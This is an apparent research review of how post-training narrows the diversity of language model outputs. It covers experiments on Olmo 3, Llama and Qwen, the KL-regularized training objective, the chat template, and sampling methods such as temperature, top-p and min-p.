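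Sourati's experiment concerns style, while Doshi and Hauser measured what the stories were about. Variety in style and variety in content can move in opposite directions. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. They tested this on the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants, without random assignment.

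### One broad answer or many different ones

A model could give nearly the same answer every time and still serve its users well if that answer contained everything a varied set would have. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that much of the diversity that seems lost after post-training has been combined into single answers. They compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 broader questions, drawing five answers to each.

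On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers shared wording with one another about twice as much as the base model's did (0.36 against 0.17). They were eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated them more helpful (4.78 out of 5 against 2.21). The base model usually answered yes or no, whereas the chat model mostly presented both sides. Lake and colleagues call this a move from distributional pluralism, in which different answers give different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of views.

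They also checked whether post-training had removed anything valuable. GPT-4 rated how much of each base-model answer the chat model's answer covered and, separately, how helpful the base-model answer was. The base-model answers with the most content missing from the chat model's answers tended to be unhelpful, so post-training had mostly removed poor material.

This is a strong argument against varied answers when the user wants information or a balanced view, because most people read one answer and the longer one serves them better. The argument is weaker when the user needs a single item, such as a name for a café. A chat model could offer ten names in one answer, but if it offered every owner the same ten, they would all be choosing from one short list. Breadth within an answer also doesn't help a program that takes a vote among answers, since voting requires separate attempts. The test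 was limited to a small model from 2023 and to questions that ask for information or advice, so it didn't cover coding, rewriting or summarising.

Newer models sometimes put the variety inside one answer, even for creative requests. Of the 750 answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' collection of time metaphors, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these came from five of the fifteen models. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all the answers and 1.86 without those 132. Of the remaining answers, 85% compared time to a river.

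### The cost in reliability

Methods that increase variety can make individual answers worse, and a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit. In the voting example, suppose that making the five tries independent also lowered the accuracy of each from 60% to 55%. The vote would then be right 59% of the time, slightly less often than one of the original tries. If someone could check the answers, the change would still be well worth making, because at least one of the five would be right 98% of the time.

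For open-ended requests, how much quality is lost when answers are more varied depends partly on how one measures it. When Jain and colleagues measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model, GPT-4o's more varied answers scored much worse. The loss almost disappeared when they counted differences that matter for the type of request and had language models grade quality against a checklist written for each prompt. The first pair of measures is a poor test of whether useful variety lowers quality, because it rewards unusual words and applies one standard of quality to both riddles and mathematics. The second pair uses GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, and these models also wrote many of the answers.

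Their remedy also depends on the model identifying the type of request. The commercial models classified about 85% of prompts correctly, but the smaller open-weight models classified only about half correctly. A model that misclassified a factual question as creative would vary its answer as instructed, and some of the variations would be false.

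## Why training narrows a model's answers

Released assistants usually give less varied answers than the base models they come from. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the difference in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It sampled ten answers per question from both the base and tuned versions, then grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The base model's ten answers formed 9.3 groups on average, compared with 3.6 for the tuned model.

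Narrowing is common but not universal. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), on some datasets, some models' answers are more varied than the data they should match.

Researchers have proposed four main causes, all of which could be true at once. The fine-tuning examples may contain too few kinds of answer. The mathematical objective of preference tuning and reinforcement learning may favour a few answers even when many are good. The people who compare answers may prefer familiar text. The chat format around every conversation may trigger a narrow way of answering.

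### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion weights. They tested the base model, the reasoning variant Think after each of its three stages of post-training, and Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, after each of its three stages. The other six versions, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about values. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt and scored only the final answers, not the reasoning.

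The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity (mean pairwise distance), as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Kept at the end | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity. Think and Instruct ended at nearly the same low level, but almost all of Think's loss came during fine-tuning, while a good part of Instruct's came during preference tuning.

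The answers lost variety in meaning but not in wording. The mean distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Think reasons before it answers, which could have caused the narrowing, so the researchers also ran it with an empty reasoning section to make it answer immediately. Its answers were no more varied at any stage of training, except for small increases on stories and on instructions with checkable format rules. The narrowness is therefore in the weights. Skipping the reasoning also lowered accuracy on geometry problems by 32 points.

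All versions ran at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At 1.0, the base model would probably have given more varied answers and post-training would have shown a larger loss of diversity.

### Removing errors or removing good answers

Some of a base model's variety consists of wrong and irrelevant answers, which training may simply remove. Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 models and found that the lost material was mostly unhelpful, which supports this explanation. Karouzos and colleagues tested the explanation on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring how much of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers.

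How much of the narrowing comes from removing wrong answers depends on the task. On instructions with checkable format rules, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted, so most of the narrowing was a real loss of variety. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics and 38% on one set of programming problems. It was under 10% on another set, HumanEval, where almost all of the narrowing came from removing wrong answers. The loss of variety among correct answers can also be small in absolute terms when the base model has little variety to lose. The base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 effective answers, against 1.3 to 1.6 after post-training.

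One practical effect of narrower answers is that voting among them helps less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of single tries, and taking the most common of 16 answers improved this by 24%. Think was right 93% of the time, and voting added only 0.4%. Much of the difference in gains arises because Think had little room to improve, and it was still far ahead of the base model after voting.

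A fairer comparison uses models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and voting improved its score by 15%, compared with 7% for Think. Variety can also matter when a program can check the answers. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct in one try (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct solved more when given 16 tries per problem (98.2% against 95.7%). On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

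This test needs correct answers, so it can't answer the question for creative work. GPT-4.1 mini preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of stories had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6. Each comparison uses only one story from each model, so a model that writes the same good story every time can win every comparison.

### Narrow fine-tuning data

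Supervised fine-tuning makes the answers in its examples more probable. If every example about time compares it to a river, the model fits the data best by moving probability from other metaphors to the river.

Karouzos and colleagues think this explains the difference between Think and Instruct. Think learned from the answers of only two models, both of which had already gone through post-training and were probably narrow. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct was fine-tuned from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Its 38% loss of diversity is what remained after this second round of training recovered about 40% of the diversity lost in the first. The broader data may have caused the recovery, but any further training might have reversed some of the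 narrowing. Fine-tuning the base model separately on each dataset would show whether the data made the difference.

Stronger evidence for the role of data comes from comparing models of different sizes. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion weights) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They collected stories that open with "Once upon a time", had another model label eight features of each, such as its genre, location and main character's name, and measured variety by the entropy of the labels. Variety increased with size among the base models but decreased among the tuned ones. *NoveltyBench* had already found the decrease among tuned models. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several stories at once, increased variety, but not to the level of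 the base models.

Springer and colleagues argue that larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely and so absorb more of its narrowness. Companies may tune their small and large models differently, so the released models alone can't show this, and the researchers also fine-tuned models themselves. Models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced the variety further. The greater loss in larger models is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning only removes bad answers, since a larger base model presumably has fewer to remove.

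A model can also repeat words that are rare in its data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) analyzes 20,000 stories that models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote in response to simple prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contain at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". Only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of them. The name Elias occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, 53 times in the post-training stories and about 3 times in published novels.

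The models' stories do not match the proportions of the data as a whole. This may be because many of the post-training stories are fan fiction and other replies to specific requests, while a bare "Write a story" may resemble only the requests for generic fiction, where the lighthouse stories are concentrated. The later stages of training may also amplify the pattern. The eleven words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories in preference tuning, and 10.9% of those in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the safest stories that remain.

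### The training objective

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning push a model towards answers with high rewards. Maximising the average reward alone would mean always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if a hundred others scored almost as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes this as a flaw in the standard approach that leads to collapse. Many developers therefore add a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. With this penalty, the best possible result has a simple form:

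tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO is designed to produce the same distribution.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this formula to compare any two answers:

ratio after training = ratio before training × exp(difference in reward / β)

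Small differences in reward can therefore become very large differences in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. The higher-scoring answer becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other with β = 1, 2.7 times as likely with β = 0.1, and about 10^43 times as likely with β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. At that setting, the model will practically never give the other answer, even if a reader could not tell which was better.

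Equal rewards don't produce variety either. If every correct solution to a mathematics problem earns a reward of 1, training doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two of them. A correct solution that was 15 times as likely as another correct one before training is still 15 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of β. Training of this kind shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones without making the right ones more evenly spread.

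A KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, but variety depends on how large those probabilities are, which in turn depends on β and the rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the probabilities stay above zero and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but a probability of 10^−43 is also above zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the expected reward, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

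The penalty also carries the starting model's preferences into the tuned model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens even if the reward model reflects human preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the starting model suggests coffee 90% of the time. With β = 1, the formula multiplies how often the starting model suggests each drink by the share of people who prefer it. Coffee gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and tea gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the tuned model suggests coffee 86% of the time. If the starting model never suggests tea, the tuned model never will either. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but disappear, preference collapse. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to produce it.

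They found the conditions for this in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they drew two answers to the same prompt, the starting model often gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's scores were much closer. Length may be the cause, because a short answer can be far more probable than a long one. This evidence concerns exact texts, and a model can strongly favour one text over another without favouring the idea it expresses.

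These results describe perfect optimisation, and real training stops well short of it. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty. This is weak evidence that the objective does little harm in practice, because the models had not changed much. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, against 56% for the base model, and their stories were judged no better than the base model's. The loss also varied with the kind of reward. The model rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the diversity, while those rewarded for working programs kept 88%. For Instruct, reinforcement learning on top of the earlier stages removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning narrows answers mainly on the tasks that its reward covers.

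### A preference for typical text

The formula takes the rewards as given. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that the rewards favour familiar answers, because people tend to like text that is predictable and easy to read. Psychologists have found, for example, that people like something more simply because they have been exposed to it. If the people who compare answers share this tendency, training will reward an answer for being typical as well as for being good.

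To express this mathematically, the paper uses the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is:

reward = true value + α × log(base probability)

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model, with the base model as the starting point, turns the second term into a power of the base probability, since exp((α/β) × log p) equals p^(α/β). Multiplying by the starting probability p gives:

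tuned probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(true value / β)

If several answers have the same true value, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. Among them, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 2.3. With a power of 5, the first joke would have a probability of 0.92. The preference for typical text shifts probability toward the most likely joke, even though all three are equally good.

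To check whether α is positive, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave 0.46 to 0.49. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although GPT-4, not people, made the judgements in one of them.

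These estimates show that raters favour probable text, but do not show that the raters are biased. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, relevance or completeness, and a base model also gives a low probability to clumsy or off-topic text. Some of the measured preference could therefore be a preference for better writing. The formula would still concentrate the model's answers, but some of the answers it suppressed would be worse than those it favoured. A direct test would need pairs that differ only in how conventional they are, such as two equally polished jokes, one common and one unusual.

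The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimates of α are for the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the estimate of 0.57 must therefore be divided by 200, which gives about 0.003. With β = 0.1, the power would be only 1.03, and the three jokes would keep almost the same probabilities. With β = 0.001, it would be about 3.9, and the first joke's probability would rise to 0.86. The same raters could have almost no effect on variety or a large one, depending on the training setting β.

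A "typical" answer is not necessarily a common word. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. The models' most popular answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 categories. Asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, though it ranked 113th among the 122 words they gave by frequency in ordinary text. A base model could still assign "serendipity" a high probability as a reply to that request, so these results don't refute the theory, but they rule out its simplest version, in which "typical" just means common.

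Supervised fine-tuning doesn't compare answers, so raters' preferences cannot directly explain the 62% that Think lost at that stage. Those preferences could have contributed only through the models that wrote the training examples.

### The chat template

Chat software wraps each message in a template of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Models see these markers throughout post-training but rarely in ordinary text. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template to test whether the markers themselves reduce variety.

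Without the chat template, answers were more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons (five models on nine tasks). For Llama 3 8B, the semantic distance between completions of a short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. A request for 1,024 random news headlines produced stories about sport, health and politics with the bare prompt, but almost only science news with the template. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or using plain labels for the user and the assistant, recovered only part of the variety, so the dialogue layout seems to matter as well as the exact markers.

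Yun and colleagues found that the template made the first tokens of an answer much more predictable. Yang (2026) similarly reports in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that post-training sharply concentrates probability on fewer options at the start of an answer. Losing options there reduces variety the most, because the first few tokens often decide what an answer is about.

Removing the template can also make answers worse. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with the template and then ran it without. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%, and its score for following instructions roughly halved. On general requests, its best answer out of 32 was worse than with the template. Some of the extra variety therefore probably came from poor answers, which the diversity scores did not exclude. Without the template, the model is partly outside the conditions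 of its post-training and may behave more like a base model. If so, the template mostly triggers narrowing that the model learned in training.

Fine-tuning the same model without any template indicates that the template is a real but partial cause of the narrowing. The model trained without it gave clearly more varied answers on some tasks, such as explanations, where the semantic distance rose from 0.46 to 0.59. On two short-story tasks the difference was small (0.36 against 0.40, and 0.38 against 0.39). This model also gave better answers to general requests, so the template was not needed for quality. These results don't conflict with the Olmo 3 test, which removed the model's reasoning and not the chat format.

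### Why studies blame different stages

Studies disagree about which stage of training reduces diversity most. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the diversity of OLMo-2-7B fell at every stage, in tests specified in advance. Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning did the most to make a model's answers resemble those of other models, and that later stages changed little. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found the opposite. In Liu's work, supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After post-training, all the answers had the same meaning for 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions.

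Much of the disagreement comes from how much diversity remained after the earlier training stages. In Olmo 3, DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity from Instruct but only 4% from Think, which had little left, although both used the same pool of prompts. A study of a model with varied fine-tuning data will therefore tend to attribute the loss to preference tuning, while a study of a model fine-tuned on the outputs of one or two others will tend to attribute it to fine-tuning.

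The studies also measure different things. Parikh's score shows how closely a model's answers match those of other models, while Karouzos and colleagues measure how much one model's answers differ from each other. If fine-tuning changes the tree a model usually names from elm to oak, the other models' usual answer, Parikh's score shows the model moving much closer to the others, but its own answers are as repetitive as before. The task matters too, because a story or a worked solution can stay varied in ways that a one-word answer can't. Comparisons of only a base model and a finished assistant, such as the one in *The Alignment Tax*, cannot show which training stage narrowed the answers.

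*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback on the same data. The data are questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Each method was used to train models to favour one side, and that side became dominant, including on topics absent from the training. Under supervised fine-tuning, models chose it on nearly every new question after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The experiment doesn't rank the methods, because their training strengths aren't comparable, but it shows that each of them can narrow a model when the data are one-sided.

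### Whether the missing answers are still there

A model whose answers have narrowed may still be able to produce the ones it has stopped giving. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that much of the base model's variety survives training and that a different prompt can bring it out, but Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is run cannot solve the problem alone.

Dierking and colleagues tested this for opposing values by separating what a model says by default from what it can say on request. Before training, the models could easily answer from either side when instructed to. As training continued, they became worse at taking the untrained side, and eventually they often chose the trained answer whichever side the prompt specified. They kept the ability to take the untrained side longer in free text, where some could still argue for an option they no longer picked in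 multiple-choice questions.

Most of these failures were not refusals. The models had usually also lost the ability to recognise which answer matched the requested view. When the researchers trained them only to identify the matching answer, they regained much of their ability to take the other side, while their default answers stayed mostly the same.

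## Temperature and cut-off rules

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, and cut-off rules remove the least probable tokens before the draw. Both need little computation, and almost every program that runs language models offers them. They can make answers more varied, but the model's ranking of the tokens limits how much.

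### How the settings work

Temperature is a single number, T. The software raises each token's probability p_i to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + … )

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near 0, the most probable token gets almost all the probability, and above 1, the probabilities move closer together. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0, as La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*.

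Higher temperatures also give more probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Each of them is very unlikely, but together they can outweigh the sensible ones. A cut-off rule keeps only the tokens at the top of the ranking and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Three rules are common:

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Where the good tokens must end for it to work |
|---|---|---|
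| Top-k | The k most probable tokens | At about the same rank every time |
| Top-p (nucleus sampling) | The smallest top-ranked group whose probabilities add up to at least p | At about the same total probability every time |
| Min-p | Every token with p_i ≥ b × p_max, where p_max is the highest probability and b is a setting such as 0.05 | At about the same fraction of the top token's probability every time |

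The right cut-off changes within a single answer. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, illustrates this with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%, and top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". In a fight scene that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", several words fit, and min-p keeps "was", "lasted", "left" and others.

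Researchers keep proposing new cut-off rules, but most of them sort the tokens by probability and drop everything below some point in the list. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows this for ten of the twelve rules it lists. Given the same probabilities, any two of these ten differ only in how far down the list they cut.

### A worked example

Suppose at some step ten tokens would lead to a valid answer. One has probability 0.6 and the other nine have 0.03 each. Another 1,300 tokens would lead to an invalid answer, and each has probability 0.0001. At temperature 1, the invalid tokens have a combined probability of 13%.

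At temperature 2 the software takes the square root of every probability before rescaling. The top token becomes 0.775, the other valid tokens become 0.173 each, and the invalid ones become 0.01 each. The 1,300 invalid tokens add up to 13 out of a total of 15.3, so they get 85% of the probability after rescaling. The table shows the effect of different cut-offs applied after the temperature.

| Temperature | Cut-off | Invalid share | Effective number of valid tokens |
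|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 13% | 3.7 |
| 2 | None | 85% | 8.2 |
| 2 | Top-k, k = 10 | 0% | 8.2 |
| 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 83% | 8.2 |
| 2 | Min-p, b = 0.05 | 0% | 8.2 |
| 3 | Min-p, b = 0.05 | 94% | 9.3 |

Top-p hardly helps here. At temperature 2 the ten valid tokens hold only 15% of the probability, so top-p must include about 1,150 invalid tokens to reach 90%. Min-p works at temperature 2 but fails at temperature 3, because raising the temperature also lowers its effective threshold. Applying min-p with a setting of b after temperature T keeps the same tokens as applying it with b^T before temperature. With b = 0.05, the threshold is 1/400 of the top token's original probability at temperature 2 and 1/8,000 at temperature 3. Each invalid token originally has 1/6,000 of the top token's probability, so they all pass at temperature 3.

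The order in which temperature and the cut-off are applied therefore matters for top-p and min-p. Applying top-p first would keep 310 tokens instead of more than 1,100, and the invalid share at temperature 2 would be 56%. By default, llama.cpp applies the cut-off first, while vLLM applies the temperature first.

Keeping the top ten tokens solves the problem completely, but only because the valid tokens rank first. Suppose instead that four of the nine tokens at 0.03 are invalid, and that four valid tokens are somewhere among the 1,300 at 0.0001. With the top ten at temperature 2, about 30% of draws are invalid and those four valid tokens never appear. A cut-off guaranteed to include them must keep the whole list, which makes 89% of draws invalid.

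### Validity and diversity

Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a general account of this trade-off. They define validity as the probability that a model's answer is valid. They measure diversity by discarding the invalid answers and applying the 0-to-1 score from the weekday example to the rest. For the single token above, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers validity from 0.87 to 0.15 and raises diversity from 0.37 to 0.82. Diversity can reach 1 only if every valid answer is equally likely. That is a sensible target for "Name a random US state" but a doubtful one for a story, because some valid stories are better than others.

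A model's token probabilities can be poorly calibrated in order or in shape. They are order calibrated if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one, and shape calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. Four of the fifty US states begin with "New", so a shape-calibrated model asked to name a state should start with "New" 8% of the time and "Texas" 2% of the time. Shape calibration guarantees order calibration, because invalid tokens get zero probability, but order calibration does not guarantee shape calibration. The first version of the worked example has perfect order and poor shape, and moving four valid tokens into the tail breaks the order too. The researchers do not trace either failure to a stage of training, although the narrowing during post-training is an obvious possible cause of poor shape calibration.

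### How small losses add up over an answer

Two theorems describe what happens over many tokens, and the first concerns cut-offs. At each step, precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid answers the model can still reach. Over a whole answer, each is the product of its values at every step, so small losses compound.

If a set share of finished answers must be valid, the variety a cut-off rule can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of steps at which valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking. Suppose an answer has 50 such steps, and at each one any cut-off with at least 99% precision throws away at least 10% of the valid answers. If 90% of finished answers must be valid, precision can fall below 99% at only about ten steps, because 0.99^10 is about 0.9. Each of the other 40 steps keeps at most 90% of the valid answers that remain,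 so under 2% are still reachable at the end (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015).

The conclusion depends on many such steps occurring, which is an empirical question. The theorem also assumes that the sampler draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Real samplers draw in proportion to probability, so an invalid token with probability 0.0001 does much less damage than the theorem implies. But a valid token with that probability is also drawn very rarely, so keeping it adds little variety.

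The second theorem concerns temperature without any cut-off. It assumes that all valid answers have the same length, that the number of valid next tokens depends only on the position, that the valid tokens always rank first, and that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Even under these generous assumptions, high validity requires a steep fall, because otherwise the tokens ranked after the last valid one would have too much probability. A steep fall also makes the probabilities of the valid tokens unequal.

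For example, a model generating random digits has ten valid tokens at each position. For 95% of draws to be valid, each token can be at most 0.74 times as likely as the one ranked above it. The ten digits then have an effective number of 7.4, which is a diversity of 0.74. Diversity is at most 0.74^4, or 0.30, for four digits in a row and 0.05 for ten. As the required validity approaches 100%, each position with more than one valid token reduces diversity by at least half.

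A cut-off after the last valid token would avoid this loss because, under the assumptions, every valid token ranks above every invalid one. Combining temperature with a cut-off therefore fails only if a model has both the badly shaped distribution covered by the temperature theorem and the badly ordered tokens covered by the cut-off theorem.

### Tests of order

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models. To measure order, they took a partly written answer, forced the model to continue with a chosen token, and let it finish by always picking the most probable next token. Another model then graded the result for grammar, sense and overall quality, and the token counted as valid if the grade was high. These labels agreed with human ones 81% of the time on 100 texts, so they are fairly noisy.

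In one test, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a short story that began with "In". The next token at rank 201 led to "In Obsidian City, the streetlamps were made of captured starlight", which got full marks. The token at rank 208 produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which got a grade of 7. The token at rank 35,007 led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle, which also got full marks. Any cut-off low enough to include the droid story's token also admits many broken openings.

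Longer tests covered three consecutive tokens, with 100 candidates at each, on prompts from *NoveltyBench*. The researchers chose the best possible cut-off separately at every step, so the results don't depend on any particular rule. The trade-off between precision and recall worsened with each token. Larger models did only slightly better. Across nine model sizes, recall at 80% precision stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

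To see how much this harms finished answers, they compared the usual rules with an oracle, a reference method that uses information no real sampler has. The oracle drew only from tokens labelled valid for the first two steps, and then the model continued normally. For each real rule, they tried many temperatures and cut-offs and reported the most diverse setting with a validity of at least 0.8.

| Method | Embedding diversity | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU; lower is more varied) |
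|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 | 0.86 |

With two steps of help, the oracle scored highest, which suggests that the valid tokens lost to cut-offs would have led to different answers. Its gap over top-k is small next to the spread in the results, about ±0.15. The oracle also drew its first token evenly from up to 1,000 valid ones, which corrected the shape of the probabilities as well as their order and may explain some of its advantage.

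### Tests of shape

Stories have no complete list of valid answers, so the researchers used requests that do: random digits, random digits with a limit on their sum, and a random US state. This let them compute the probability of every valid answer exactly instead of estimating it from samples. With Olmo 3, raising the temperature made the digit sequences more varied but less often valid. This trade-off got worse as the sequences grew from two digits to four, and worse still with the limit on the sum. For US states, higher temperatures moved a lot of probability to invalid answers long before the fifty states became equally likely.

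The most informative comparison used a weaker oracle, which was given only the number of valid tokens at each step and kept that many from the top of the ranking. For US states in Llama 3.1 8B, this oracle reached 1.0 on both validity and diversity, so the valid tokens ranked first. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because their thresholds put the cut in the wrong place. On digits with a limited sum, where the valid digits depend on the earlier ones, the oracle also fell short, so the ranking was also wrong. Results for digits without that limit are less clear. The paper's main text reports that the oracle did not easily reach high diversity in Llama 3.1 8B, while the appendix, which covers four model families, reports that it often came close to the ideal.

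When valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, these results rule out recovering the full range of valid answers with a better cut-off alone, because no rule based on rank can separate the two. Banayeeanzade and colleagues claim more broadly that no method relying on such filtering can effectively recover diversity, but in their own test on US states, a cut-off of the right size does. Nobody has established how many everyday requests resemble naming a state and how many resemble writing a story.

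It is also unclear how much of the lost variety people would want, since two stories that start with different tokens can have the same plot. The results do not apply to methods that use more than rank, such as a separate validity check or a comparison of whole answers by meaning. They also do not apply to prompts and training that change the probabilities.

### The dispute over min-p

One cut-off rule could still be better than another within these limits, and the most public argument about this is over min-p. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. The small model Mistral 7B scored 18.4% on GSM8K with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at temperature 1.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores at temperature 2 were 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with top-p.

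The GPQA result is weaker than it looks because the questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Min-p kept the model's answers readable at a temperature where top-p did not, but its score of 26% is no evidence that the answers were informed. At temperature 0.7, min-p scored 29.2% and top-p scored 29.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge creative writing. Min-p at temperature 1.5 beat plain sampling at temperature 1 in 56.5% of comparisons. Repeating the run with a different random seed gave 52.9%, within the margin of error of an even split. In addition, 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, and the paper reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p.

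*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-analysed the ratings. The original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without a cut-off. It had also pooled every setting into one test, including top-p at 0.1, which leaves the model very few tokens to choose from and received diversity ratings of about 2 out of 10. The re-analysis excluded that setting and compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, on quality and on diversity, at three temperatures, for 12 tests in total. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after correction for the number of tests.

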